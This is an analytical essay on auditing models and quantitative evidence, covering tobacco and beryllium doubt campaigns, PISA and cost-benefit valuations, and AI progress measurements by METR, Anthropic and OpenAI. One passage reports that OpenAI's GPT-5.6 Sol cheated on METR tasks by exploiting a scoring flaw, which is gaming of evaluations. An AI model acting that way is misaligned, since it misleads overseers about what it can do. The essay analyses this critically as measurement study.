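Saltelli and colleagues take their best-known example from the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who describe how tobacco companies exaggerated the uncertainty about whether smoking damages health. Oreskes and Conway argue that climate sceptics did the same with the human causes of global warming. Oreskes had argued in 1994 that evidence can support a model but never prove it true. A company fighting regulation could quote this accurately, but a limitation that all models share is no reason to reject one in particular, or to think it overestimates the danger.

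A second example is beryllium, a light metal whose dust can cause a serious lung disease. David Michaels, an epidemiologist and former US official, has described how the beryllium industry emphasised uncertainty to prevent regulators from setting a stricter exposure limit. His account also covers the fight over the Data Quality Act, a US law on the quality of the information that federal agencies publish. Michaels took part in debates about regulation, so an auditor should also examine the industry's evidence before deciding whether a particular objection was unfounded.

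Critics had similar suspicions about the Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in January 2006. Robert Shull called it an attempt to "bog the [regulatory] process down, in the name of transparency". Others believed it was one in a series of measures, including rules on information quality and requirements for cost-benefit analysis, that the OMB used to weaken regulation in general.

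The OMB's case for openness was nevertheless close to Saltelli's. In its 2002 guidelines, the office said outsiders should be able to replicate an agency's results, so that the public can judge how much those results depend on the agency's analytic choices. Rule 5 sets much the same requirement. Saltelli and colleagues cite the guidelines with approval but concede that people can use transparency as a pretext for delay.

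Saltelli and Funtowicz reply that the best defence against obstruction is to develop models openly from the start, rather than protect them from scrutiny. This deals with accusations of secrecy, but it doesn't limit the work of answering objections, because an opponent can request another analysis each time the agency completes one. An agency also needs a deadline for objections and a published standard for which of them justify more work.

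### Sincere and strategic doubt

Under the 2014 wording of rule 3, the auditor checks whether anyone misjudged the uncertainty to get a preferred result, which seems to require knowing their motives. The auditor can't tell from any of the seven rules whether someone who raises a doubt believes it, but in practice can examine the doubt itself.

The first check on a claimed uncertainty is whether it could change the decision. Suppose a regulator would adopt a limit on workplace dust if it prevented at least 20 cases of disease a year, and estimates that it would prevent 50 to 200. If a manufacturer argues that the true number could be as low as 30, the limit is justified even if the manufacturer is right. If the manufacturer argues that the number could be as low as 5, the doubt could change the decision, and the regulator should examine the evidence for it carefully.

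If researchers measured the workers' exposure badly, the true risk could be higher or lower than they estimated. Anyone who cites the poor measurements only to argue for a lower risk should explain why. They may have a good reason. For example, if the instruments are known to underestimate exposure, a given amount of dust does less harm than the study suggests.

It also helps to ask what evidence would settle the matter, how long it would take to collect and what would happen in the meantime. These questions help to show the consequences of waiting, which a regulator chooses to accept by postponing a decision. They don't reliably distinguish sincere critics from strategic ones, because a sincere critic may not know the answers and a strategic critic can prepare convincing ones.

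Wide ranges can also be misused. Davies and colleagues estimated that school closures, social distancing, protection of the elderly and home isolation together would reduce deaths from 570,000 to 290,000. The range for the second figure was 56,000 to 900,000, which overlaps heavily with the range of 150,000 to 1,200,000 for doing nothing. An opponent could cite this overlap to claim that the measures might make no difference. But if a more infectious virus raises both figures, they are likely to be high or low together. The modeller should run the model with and without the measures for each set of inputs and report the range of the differences. If the measures save lives in nearly every pair of runs, the overlap is not evidence against them.

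### METR's time horizons

METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, published revised time horizons for leading AI models in January 2026. They are a useful test of rule 3 because the main result, the doubling time, depends on the year chosen as the start of the trend, and no interval around the result accounts for that choice. The first two columns below show METR's figures. The other two are calculated from these, and the last uses the earlier example of a horizon that grows from one hour to 160.

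| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Growth in a year | From 1 to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 21 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 32 months |
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 47 months |

The shortest doubling time comes from the shortest period, as the correlation in the mortgage formula did, but it may still be right. If progress sped up around 2024, a trend from 2019 mixes two rates and is too slow for the present, though a trend from 2024 will exaggerate future progress if the faster pace is temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, puts current growth at about tenfold a year, which implies a doubling time of 110 days. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of the computing budget. A forecaster who is unsure should treat the start year as another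 uncertain input, or show the results for all three start years.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR used a larger set of tasks for its January update, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while those for two later models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, rose by 55 and 11 per cent. These changes make the trend steeper. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to that of the GPT-4 version that fell furthest grew by a factor of 3.6, which adds almost two doublings over the same period.

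METR pointed out that the new doubling time was within the confidence interval for the old one, but explained why this was less reassuring than it sounds. The interval describes how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks. Because the old and new sets overlap substantially, one would expect the two estimates to be closer together than the interval suggests. Leaving out this explanation would have made METR's results look firmer.

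In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent. This was an honest error in the sense used above, and it was small, since a 20 per cent reduction amounts to about a month of progress at a doubling time of 89 days.

METR's June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed a far larger uncertainty. The model's time horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Suppose that a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, and succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 30 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if those attempts are left out and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The 50 per cent horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks by the first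 method and longer by the other two.

No method of scoring cheating is right for every purpose. An employer who wants to know how much work the model can complete should count cheating as failure. Somebody worried about dangerous abilities might not, because a model that cheated on a task may have been able to do it honestly. The difference between 11 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or more than 13 months of progress even at the fastest of METR's three rates. METR published all three time estimates and said they were not robust. It also considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and two of the three estimates are above that limit.

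METR has therefore done the opposite of what rule 3 warns against, and anyone who quotes only one of the three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol restores the false precision that METR avoided. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's regularly updated results page, links to the analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can recalculate the trend with other choices. METR also says there that it may skip some models because its capacity is limited, so an auditor could check whether the trend would change if the missing models were better or worse than their neighbours.

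A newer estimate uses a different measure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on tasks that it had to answer without first writing out its reasoning. The testers estimated a 50 per cent horizon of between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes, and cautioned that Astra was close to the top of what their tasks could measure. Their earlier median forecast, from data up to April 2026, was that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and even the bottom of the new range is above that. These minutes can't be compared with METR's hours, because METR's tests allow a model to reason and work step by step. A reader who didn't know this might see half an hour for Astra next to 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and conclude that OpenAI's newer model was worse.

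## Framing and the interests of the modeller

The figures of half an hour for GPT-6 Astra and 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol can both be right because the testers asked different questions. Framing includes choosing the question and deciding which effects count, whose point of view matters and what to leave out. Rule 6, on doing the right sums, and the manifesto's "mind the framing" deal with these choices. Rule 1 deals with using mathematics rhetorically, to impress or persuade rather than to inform.

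### The wrong question and the rhetorical answer

Statisticians call a false alarm a type I error and a missed effect a type II error. A type III error is a correct answer to the wrong question. In 2012, Saltelli and colleagues narrowed the term to mean framing an issue to exclude people with a legitimate stake in it. Rule 6 takes its wording from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who thought doing the right sums was much harder than doing the sums right.

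A modeller can make this error in good faith. Lo Piano and colleagues describe a study of how to feed the world in 2050 that looked to better farming techniques and changes of diet for solutions. It did not consider how unequal power in the food trade affects developing countries. Even if the study's calculations were perfect, an official in a poor country that depends on imported grain could reasonably object that it did not address that country's problem.

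Convenience can also determine which question a modeller asks. Dutch researchers use "lampposting" to mean studying the uncertainties that are easiest to study. The term comes from the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the garden but searches under a street lamp because the light is better there.

Rhetorical use is harder to establish because it depends on the user's purpose. Saltelli and colleagues illustrate it with a Douglas Adams novel in which a computer program constructs a plausible argument for whatever decision its user wants. The 2022 wording of rule 1 gives two signs of rhetorical use, a model larger than the task needs and conclusions that go beyond what the model was built for. Lo Piano and colleagues found that most economic evaluations of nutrition policy use Markov chains, which simulate people moving between states such as healthy and ill, although less demanding methods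 exist. Researchers may use Markov chains to impress, or they may have learned the method from earlier papers in their field.

A lobbyist can use a model rhetorically even when it addresses the right question, while a sincere researcher can commit a type III error by answering the wrong one. Rerunning the model with other plausible inputs may expose the lobbyist's choices, but it won't correct a type III error. Saltelli and colleagues blur this distinction by giving Yucca Mountain as an example of a type III error. The modellers there asked a sensible question, how fast water would reach the waste, but according to critics they got the answer wrong.

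### The argument for examining interests

In the manifesto, Saltelli and colleagues say that a model's results at least partly reflect "the interests, disciplinary orientations and biases of the developers". Their case for examining these influences has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's results depend on choices that the evidence does not settle.
2. Modellers tend to make those choices in line with their interests, discipline or values.
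3. People who use the results cannot see this from the output.
4. Modellers should therefore disclose their choices and interests, and other people should examine them.

The dispute over the discount rate in the Stern Review is evidence that a model's results can depend on the modeller's choices, but how much they do varies from model to model. If every plausible choice leads to the same decision, the modeller's interests make no difference to that decision, so an auditor should do the sensitivity analysis before investigating anyone's motives.

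There is less evidence that choices follow interests. *The fallacy of evidence based policy* (2015) quotes the medical researcher John Ioannidis, who argued that a research finding is less likely to be true when financial and other interests in the field are greater. His claim is about research in general and doesn't measure how often modellers make choices that favour themselves. A modeller's academic discipline can also influence choices, even when nobody profits. Lo Piano and colleagues found that global hydrological models treat irrigation as an engineering problem and ignore farmers' own practices, which strongly affect how much water crops need. Choices can also work against the modeller's message, as with the Ecological Footprint's assumption about ageing forests.

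The third premise is true of a bare number, which looks the same whatever choices produced it. A user with access to the code can find the choices it contains, but will find it harder to notice what the modellers left out. Saltelli and colleagues quote Joseph Stiglitz's comparison of models to blinders, which direct attention to some things by hiding others. Some choices appear nowhere in the code. Lo Piano and colleagues quote the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who observed that governments often settle a political programme in advance by choosing which experts will advise them.

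Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if disclosure does more good than harm, and disclosure can reveal trade secrets or private data. Another possible remedy is to keep science and politics apart. Anne Glover, a former chief scientific adviser to the President of the European Commission, recommended this after complaining that evidence-based policy too often becomes policy-based evidence. *The fallacy of evidence based policy* rejects her remedy because facts and values can't be separated cleanly. A strict separation could still stop a minister from pressing for a different answer, but it wouldn't remove the modellers' own values from the work.

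### What a motive can tell an auditor

A modeller's motive doesn't show that a result is false. Both tobacco companies and charities can get a calculation right or wrong, so someone who rejects a number because of who paid for it hasn't found anything wrong with it.

The usual reply is that knowing the modellers' motive helps an auditor decide where to look. If there is time to check only ten of forty assumptions, it makes sense to start with those that affect the answer and favour the people who made them. The auditor can replace each one with the choice a competent opponent would have made, recalculate, and disregard the motive if the conclusion still holds.

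This reply is sound, but it can introduce a bias of its own. Suppose a developer's estimate of the benefits of a sea wall contains three mistakes that each add £10 million and two that each subtract £10 million, so the estimate is £10 million too high. An auditor who looks only for mistakes in the developer's favour will remove the first three and leave the estimate £20 million too low. Auditors can consider motive when deciding what to check first, but they must look for errors in both directions.

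### The value of a statistical life

A technical term can contain a value judgement that few of its users notice. The manifesto's examples include "cost–benefit", "ecosystem services" and "evidence-based policy", all of which presuppose a view of what matters, such as sustainability or profit. Its most detailed example is the value of a statistical life, which it loosely defines as the cost of averting a death.

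Economists often calculate the value of a statistical life from what people would pay to reduce a small risk. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay £20 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die, and together they would pay £2 million, so the value is £2 million. People in a poorer town might be able to afford only £5 each, which gives a value of £500,000.

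Now suppose that each town could build a flood barrier that costs £30 million and saves 20 lives. The benefit is £40 million in the richer town and £10 million in the poorer one, so the calculation favours building only the richer town's barrier. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion relies on a judgement that the ability to pay should determine whom the government protects. Using the same average value for everyone avoids this result, but it also relies on a judgement about fairness.

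Saltelli and colleagues object that putting a monetary value on a life can make political decisions look rigorous and so disguise them as technical ones. They allow that it may have a place in choosing public-health policies. Leaving out the number would not remove the judgement, since a government that refuses to spend £30 million to save 20 lives has implicitly valued each at less than £1.5 million. It is better to state the value and show how the decision changes with other values.

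### Sand and storms

The US Army Corps of Engineers used GENESIS, a model of shoreline erosion, to support cost-benefit assessments of projects to preserve beaches. According to the manifesto, the cost-benefit model could not realistically predict how waves erode a beach or how well adding sand would work, and it was easy to manipulate to make projects look beneficial. Saltelli and colleagues say a fairer assessment would have considered extreme storms, which dominate erosion.

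Suppose new sand costs $12 million and prevents $2 million of damage each year it stays in place. If ordinary waves wear it away in ten years, the benefit is $20 million and the project is worthwhile. If a storm is likely to remove it after four years, the benefit is only $8 million and the project loses money. A modeller who leaves out storms can therefore reverse the decision, even if every other calculation is correct.

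The Corps had an interest in the result because it plans and builds such projects. The manifesto says that people could easily manipulate the model, but it does not show that anyone did. If the engineers left out storms because they were hard to model, they made a type III error, since they answered a question about ordinary waves when the decision depended on storms. If they adjusted the model to justify a project they wanted approved, that was rhetorical use. The manifesto's evidence comes from a book co-edited by two of its signatories, Daniel Sarewitz and Roger Pielke Jr, so an auditor should return to the project files before accusing anyone.

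### What PISA leaves out

The OECD has run its PISA tests every three years since 2000, and 79 countries took part in 2018. In 2014, critics published an open letter in The Guardian, and academics and non-governmental organisations called on the OECD to pause the tests while it reconsidered them.

Lo Piano and colleagues object first to what people infer from the scores. They cite a 2016 European Commission document claiming that a significant rise in EU countries' scores would directly lead to a measurable increase in economic output. The scores alone can't establish this. Better schooling may cause growth, but richer countries can also spend more on schools, and competent government may improve both. A forecast of growth would need evidence about what happened to economies after scores rose, with those other explanations ruled out. Without it, the claim goes beyond what the test was designed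 to measure, which rule 1 is meant to prevent.

Lo Piano and colleagues' second objection is to PISA's framing. PISA measures how well schools prepare pupils for life in "knowledge societies", typically by testing reading, mathematics and science against one international standard. It leaves out other subjects and differences between national curricula, although a country's success may depend on those differences. Lo Piano and colleagues say that this frame is in effect an economic case for education and neglects self-cultivation and emancipation. The frame is unsurprising, since the OECD, which runs PISA, is an economic organisation.

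A defender of PISA could answer that every test leaves out most of education, and that reading well helps prepare a pupil for self-cultivation as well as for work. This is a good defence of the test as a measure of three skills, but it doesn't justify using the ranking to judge whole school systems, or moving lessons from history or music to tested subjects just to improve a country's position.

The framing also affects which pupils count. Besides the official exclusions, weaker pupils are less likely to take part. Suppose 10 per cent of a country's pupils are absent and would have averaged 400 points, while the rest average 500. The country reports 500, but the average for all its pupils is 490. If the standard error is 3 points, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 494 to 506 and misses the true average. A government that wants a higher ranking benefits from these absences, so an auditor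 should check them early. However, some exclusions are reasonable because some pupils could not sensibly take the test.

As early as 2006, researchers asked for tests of how much the country rankings depend on modelling assumptions and data collection methods. According to Lo Piano and colleagues, nobody acted on these requests. Such tests would show which differences between countries are robust, but they wouldn't settle what schools are for.

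### How much of its research Anthropic has automated

AI companies now publish estimates of how much AI contributes to their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show this and that the evidence has to come from inside companies. If so, outsiders have to rely for that evidence on the companies, which have the greatest interest in the answer.

Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. As Mint explained in *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, called "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude,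 Anthropic's AI model, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

Anthropic took the scale from an outside source but applied it itself. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how people carried out the tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels on the scale.

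The choice of headline also frames the results. The same ratings put more than 90 per cent of the work at AL3 or above, 26 per cent at AL4, and none at AL5. A writer could choose the figure that alarms or reassures readers without misreporting anything. An auditor should also ask whether a task that takes an hour counts as much as one that takes a month. If Claude leads mostly short tasks, its share of the tasks will be higher than its share of the working time.

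A high figure could help Anthropic to attract investors. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic says AI systems moving towards building themselves* that the company was expected to sell shares to the public later in 2026. A high figure also supports chief executive Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. But a low figure could reduce public fears of losing control of AI, and with them the pressure for regulation. Since Anthropic could benefit either way, an auditor can't infer from its interests whether 26 per cent is more likely to be too high or too low.

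The use of Claude as a rater is easier to test. Suppose Claude leads 20 of every 100 tasks, and the rater misjudges one task in ten in either direction. The rater correctly identifies 18 of those 20 tasks, wrongly adds 8 of the other 80, and reports 26 per cent. But a rater with that error rate would have reported at least 10 per cent in February, even if Claude had led no tasks. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, a constant error of this size can't explain the increase. The error could have grown, though, if more tasks were close to the boundary between AL3 and AL4 by August.

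Outside experts could check this by rating a random sample of 400 tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Their estimate would have a margin of error of about four percentage points if each task counts equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its systems and data, partly so they can monitor metrics like this one.

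METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Diario Popular's article *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. This doesn't verify the 26 per cent, which measures the share of work that Claude leads rather than the speed of progress.

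The choice of what to measure can make a large difference. In informal polls on Slack, some Anthropic employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. That need not contradict METR's estimate if the employees were thinking of the tasks they give to Claude. If half of a project goes 12 times faster and the other half no faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster.

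METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the first is a commercial interest. METR could at least tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted material, so they know how much they are taking on trust.

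### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted an "intern-level" AI research assistant by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had met the goal "according to our measurements". It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live, in *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026), pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

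The definition doesn't give a success rate. A system could be said to meet it by completing one such task in five or nearly all of them, so it would be difficult to show that OpenAI had missed its target.

Some of OpenAI's evidence concerns how much its researchers use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days per day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends three days on a failed experiment raises the ratio as much as one that spends three days on a successful experiment.

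OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether researchers' tasks succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but they exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. This may be a case of lampposting, because research whose success is hard to judge could also be the hardest to automate. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This is compatible with a definition that includes human direction, but an auditor would want the same figure for tasks of several days, which the definition also includes.

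Meeting a public deadline makes OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, look more credible to investors and recruits. Yet the company also had reasons to sound cautious. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at the same time. OpenAI describes its measurements as preliminary and admits that the amount of code its researchers write is easy to count but hard to interpret. These admissions are useful, but *Research acceleration* describes no outside check on the classifier or on the claim that the company met its goal.

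### Critics, campaigners and forecasters

Good causes can also benefit from a high estimate. In 2012, Saltelli and colleagues recounted a dispute over AIDS in South Africa, where one model estimated that the disease killed 250,000 people in 1999. Only 375,000 people died there of all causes that year. Other models estimated 143,000 and 92,000 AIDS deaths. Saltelli and colleagues observe that the prospect of a global disaster attracts attention and funding. However, even the lowest estimate was about a quarter of all deaths, and a government reluctant to pay for treatment would have had its own reasons to prefer it. Comparing the estimates with total deaths was a better test than asking who preferred which estimate.

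Some campaigners openly produce their own figures, such as the French *statactivistes* mentioned in the manifesto, who use them to contest official numbers on poverty and inequality. But *The fallacy of evidence based policy* quotes Sarewitz as saying that experts on opposite sides effectively cancel each other out, and the more powerful interests win as they would have without the science. This is less likely if both sides agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds.

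Independent evaluators and forecasters have interests too. METR needs companies' permission to see their internal data, which gives it a reason not to offend them. Its work also attracts more attention if AI is advancing quickly. Forecasters who have publicly predicted either rapid progress or a slowdown have reputations to protect.

People with opposite aims can also favour the same number. A high estimate of automated research helps both a company seeking investors and a campaigner who wants to stop that company. If both quote 26 per cent, they do not independently confirm the figure, because both rely on Anthropic's ratings.

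## Who checks the model, and whether anyone does

Outsiders can test a figure such as Anthropic's 26 per cent only if they can see how the company produced it. Under rule 5 (aim for transparency), modellers should give them that access. Lo Piano and colleagues defend the rule by saying that black-box models "do not play well within a public debate". In 2012, Saltelli and colleagues also argued that openness helps an institution defend its authority when somebody disputes its policy. They thought it unwise for officials who use a model every day for internal "what if" questions to expect outsiders to trust it too, and warned that it takes considerable work to turn such a model into one that could stand up in court.

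### Four kinds of transparency

People use "transparency" to mean at least four things: published code, reproducible results, a plain-language account, and disclosed reasons for the modellers' choices. Suppose a health ministry multiplies 100,000 expected cases of childhood obesity by 0.07 and predicts that a tax on sugary drinks will prevent 7,000 of them.

If the ministry publishes its code, a programmer can find the 0.07. If it also publishes its data, other people can run the program and reproduce the 7,000. A plain-language account would tell parents that the ministry expects to prevent 7 per cent of cases because families will buy fewer sugary drinks. But readers still wouldn't know why the ministry chose 7 per cent. If it discloses its reasons, they may learn that the figure comes from a trial in one city, and that the ministry rejected another trial that found a reduction of 2 per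 cent. At 2 per cent, the tax would prevent only 2,000 cases.

The disclosed reasons matter most to someone deciding whether to believe the prediction, but without the code, nobody can confirm that the ministry used 0.07. Reproducing a result also does not show that it is right, because a program with a mistake gives the same wrong answer every time.

The cases that Lo Piano and colleagues reviewed in 2022 show that modellers can be transparent in one way but not in others. The developers of several global hydrological models have published their code, but without a user manual and rarely with comments explaining what each part does. Other teams have released their estimates of irrigation water while still working to make their code public. The publishers of the Ecological Footprint document their method, but outsiders have to request a separate workbook to trace its equivalence factors,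 which convert cropland, forest and other land into a common unit.

The most closed example is a model from the Joint Action on Nutrition and Physical Activity (JANPA), which researchers used to explore how policies might affect the number of overweight and obese children. The model is privately owned, and neither the public nor other modellers can examine it. Its owner could publish a clear summary and the reasons for its main assumptions without releasing the code. An independent reviewer could also run the model under a confidentiality agreement and report how much the results depend on those assumptions. The public would have to trust the reviewer, but would no longer depend entirely on the owner.

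Lo Piano and colleagues want research institutions and journals to require properly commented code, as many now require data. Commented code would help people who want to run the hydrological models, but it would help the parents in the sugar-tax example only if the comments recorded the rejected trial and someone explained them in plain language.

Publishing a model doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. Saltelli and colleagues observed in 2012 that scientists have little incentive to reproduce each other's models, because they can seldom justify the resources required. They do it mainly when an issue is already controversial. Modellers can create an incentive by paying for criticism, as the AI 2027 forecasters did, or an institution can organise the review.

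### How an audit with outsiders would run

In the 2012 procedure, the organisers first identify which institutions and groups have a stake in the issue. Anyone who wants to may help review the evidence, with or without credentials. The organisers then choose a setting, such as a jury or a workshop, which should be "safe and authorised". This presumably means that participants can criticise the model without reprisal and know that the institution has agreed to listen.

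Participants receive information in layers of increasing specialisation, an approach Saltelli and colleagues call progressive disclosure. Each person can stop at the layer that suits their interests and knowledge. Organisers have to prepare the explanation more carefully for less specialised groups.

A simple case in the European Commission's *Methodologies for analysing impacts in impact assessments, evaluations, and fitness checks* (2025) can illustrate the procedure. Analysts estimate the economic cost of an accident at a proposed chemical plant, including damage across a national border. They find with 95 per cent confidence that it would be between €2 billion and €20 billion. The amount of flammable material on the site accounts for 38 per cent of the variance. The Commission uses the case to explain sensitivity analysis, but an audit of the same model might go like this:

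1. The organisers invite the plant's engineers, the fire service, insurers, and residents on both sides of the border.
2. Everyone receives a page that explains the question, the estimate and the decision it will inform.
3. Those who want to go further receive the list of assumptions, with the reason for each.
4. Specialists receive the equations, the input distributions and the code.
5. Participants propose changes. The analysts rerun the model where they can, and report what difference each change made.

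Saltelli and colleagues say that participants should be able to use their knowledge in "inclusive and influential ways", but they don't specify what participants may change. In this example, a firefighter who knows that the access road floods could widen the range for the travel time to the plant. A resident could ask for a result the model lacks, such as how many people would have to leave their homes. The group could also object that the real question is whether to build the plant somewhere else. But it should not be able to change a measured wind speed by voting. The organisers should publish the proposals they reject and explain why, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the participants had any influence.

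Inviting everyone who wants to take part favours people with time and money. The chemical company can pay staff to attend every meeting, while a neighbour who works nights may not be able to attend any. Organisers therefore need to look for people who are missing, and may have to pay them for their time.

### What the European Union asks for

The chemical-plant example comes from the Better Regulation Toolbox, a collection of 69 tools for European Commission officials who prepare or evaluate EU laws. The Commission's *Better regulation* web page dates the current edition to 1 December 2025. Tool 65 covers uncertainty and sensitivity analysis, including the six Monte Carlo steps described earlier.

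Officials "can" extend the analysis to sensitivity auditing when the framing needs a deeper assessment or when stakeholders seriously disagree about the nature of the problem. For the chemical plant, they could stop at sensitivity analysis if everyone agreed that the question was the cost of an accident. If residents thought the question was where to put the plant, an audit would be more suitable.

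The European Commission also warns officials against "quantification at all costs", because sometimes there are too few data, or the process is too complex, for a meaningful prediction. Its short description of sensitivity auditing includes structural assumptions and subjective framing, but not the modeller's interests. It doesn't list the seven rules, but it refers readers to the 2013 version of the Latinorum paper.

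Officials can skip the audit without breaking any rule. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox* (2023) describes its contents as "guidance, tips and best practice" and says that users need not apply every tool. LUMSA's *EC - Better Regulation Toolbox 2021*, an Italian university's summary of an earlier edition, adds that officials must apply the tools linked to requirements in the separate Better Regulation guidelines, the Commission's working methods or its political commitments. Even if Tool 65 is one of these, the word "can" leaves auditing optional.

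The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, has limited power to insist on an audit. According to its *RSB Annual Report 2023*, the Board judges the evidence and logic of an assessment solely against the guidelines and the toolbox, so it would have little basis for rejecting an assessment just because nobody had audited the model. The Board also cannot question a proposal's political objectives, whereas an audit under rule 6 might conclude that the proposal addresses the wrong problem.

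Even a well-audited assessment may not describe the law that comes into force. Saltelli, Kuc-Czarnecka and colleagues (2023), in *Impact assessment culture in the European Union*, point out that the European Parliament and the Council negotiate over the Commission's text and are likely to change it, but officials do not normally revise the original assessment. If Parliament doubled the amount of flammable material allowed at the chemical plant, the old cost estimate would no longer apply.

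In 2026 the Commission announced a further reform of its procedures. A critic on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2026) argued that the reform puts speed before evidence and legitimises the Commission's growing habit of cutting back impact assessments. If so, officials will have less time for an optional audit.

Lo Piano and colleagues also cite a 2019 report by SAPEA, a consortium of European academies that gives scientific advice to the Commission, as recommending sensitivity auditing. The recommendation gives the method some scientific standing, but the academies can't oblige the Commission to follow it.

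### What the UK government asks for

British officials have stricter rules about checking, though with less public involvement. *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025) is a guide to producing and checking government analysis. Its first edition followed a review of government models by Sir Nicholas Macpherson, then the most senior official at the Treasury. He carried out the review after errors in the Department for Transport's calculations led the government in 2012 to cancel a competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line.

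In the guide, "shall" marks what is mandatory, "should" marks what officials must either do or explain why not, and "may" marks what is only a good idea. Somebody shall check every analysis, and the formal checker shall be independent of the analyst. Every analysis shall also have documentation, even if the analyst is its only user. The amount of checking needed depends on the complexity of the work and the damage an error could do, so a complicated, high-risk model may need an external review.

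The AQuA Book contains mandatory rules, but the government's wider standard for analysis says that officials "should" follow the book's detailed guidance. The book defines "should" to mean that they must comply or explain. A department could therefore argue that it may depart even from the mandatory rules if it gives a reason.

Analysts should also keep a log that records, for each assumption, who made it, when and why, who approved it, how reliable it is and how much it affects the result. In the sugar-tax example, the log would show why the ministry chose 7 per cent over 2 per cent, but the public could see this reasoning only if the ministry published the log. The Government Analysis Function encourages departments to publish models and code where possible, without making this an absolute requirement.

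The guide assigns four roles: a commissioner who requests the analysis, an analyst who does it, an independent assurer who checks it, and an approver who confirms that the checking was adequate. Assurers must consider whether the analysis suits its purpose as well as whether the calculations are correct, a requirement close to rule 6. But they judge suitability mainly by the needs of the intended users, who may not be the people the decision affects. Analysts can seek a wider range of views when they define the question, but the public has no formal role.

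The 2025 edition also has new guidance on black-box models, which include AI systems and proprietary models. The same risk assessment applies to them, although the Government Analysis Function acknowledges that getting enough transparency and finding suitable experts may be difficult. A British department that wanted to use a private model like JANPA's would still be responsible for having it checked.

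### Evidence that people use these methods

There is good evidence that British officials check some of their models. HM Revenue and Customs has a small team that reviews analysis from across the department, including a sample of its most important models. But the Department for Education's checks missed a mistake in its allocation of school funding for 2024–25. The department investigated the failure internally, and also commissioned and published an external review. Departments can rate their own procedures with the *Quality assurance maturity model*, a guide updated in September 2025, but a good rating doesn't show that a particular model is sound.

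At least one EU assessment included technical analysis. In 2012, the Commission examined the emissions that result when biofuel crops displace other farming and people clear new land for it. Its analysts ran a Monte Carlo analysis and published a range of emissions for each type of crop. This met part of rule 7, but it was not a sensitivity audit.

Outsiders could find out how common such analyses are. *Model support tools for Informed Decision Making* (2026) describes MIDAS, a public Commission database that records which models supported which EU legislative documents. A researcher could sample the assessments it lists and count how many varied the inputs together, involved outsiders in examining the assumptions, or considered other framings. Searching only for the phrase "sensitivity auditing" would miss officials who did these things without using the term.

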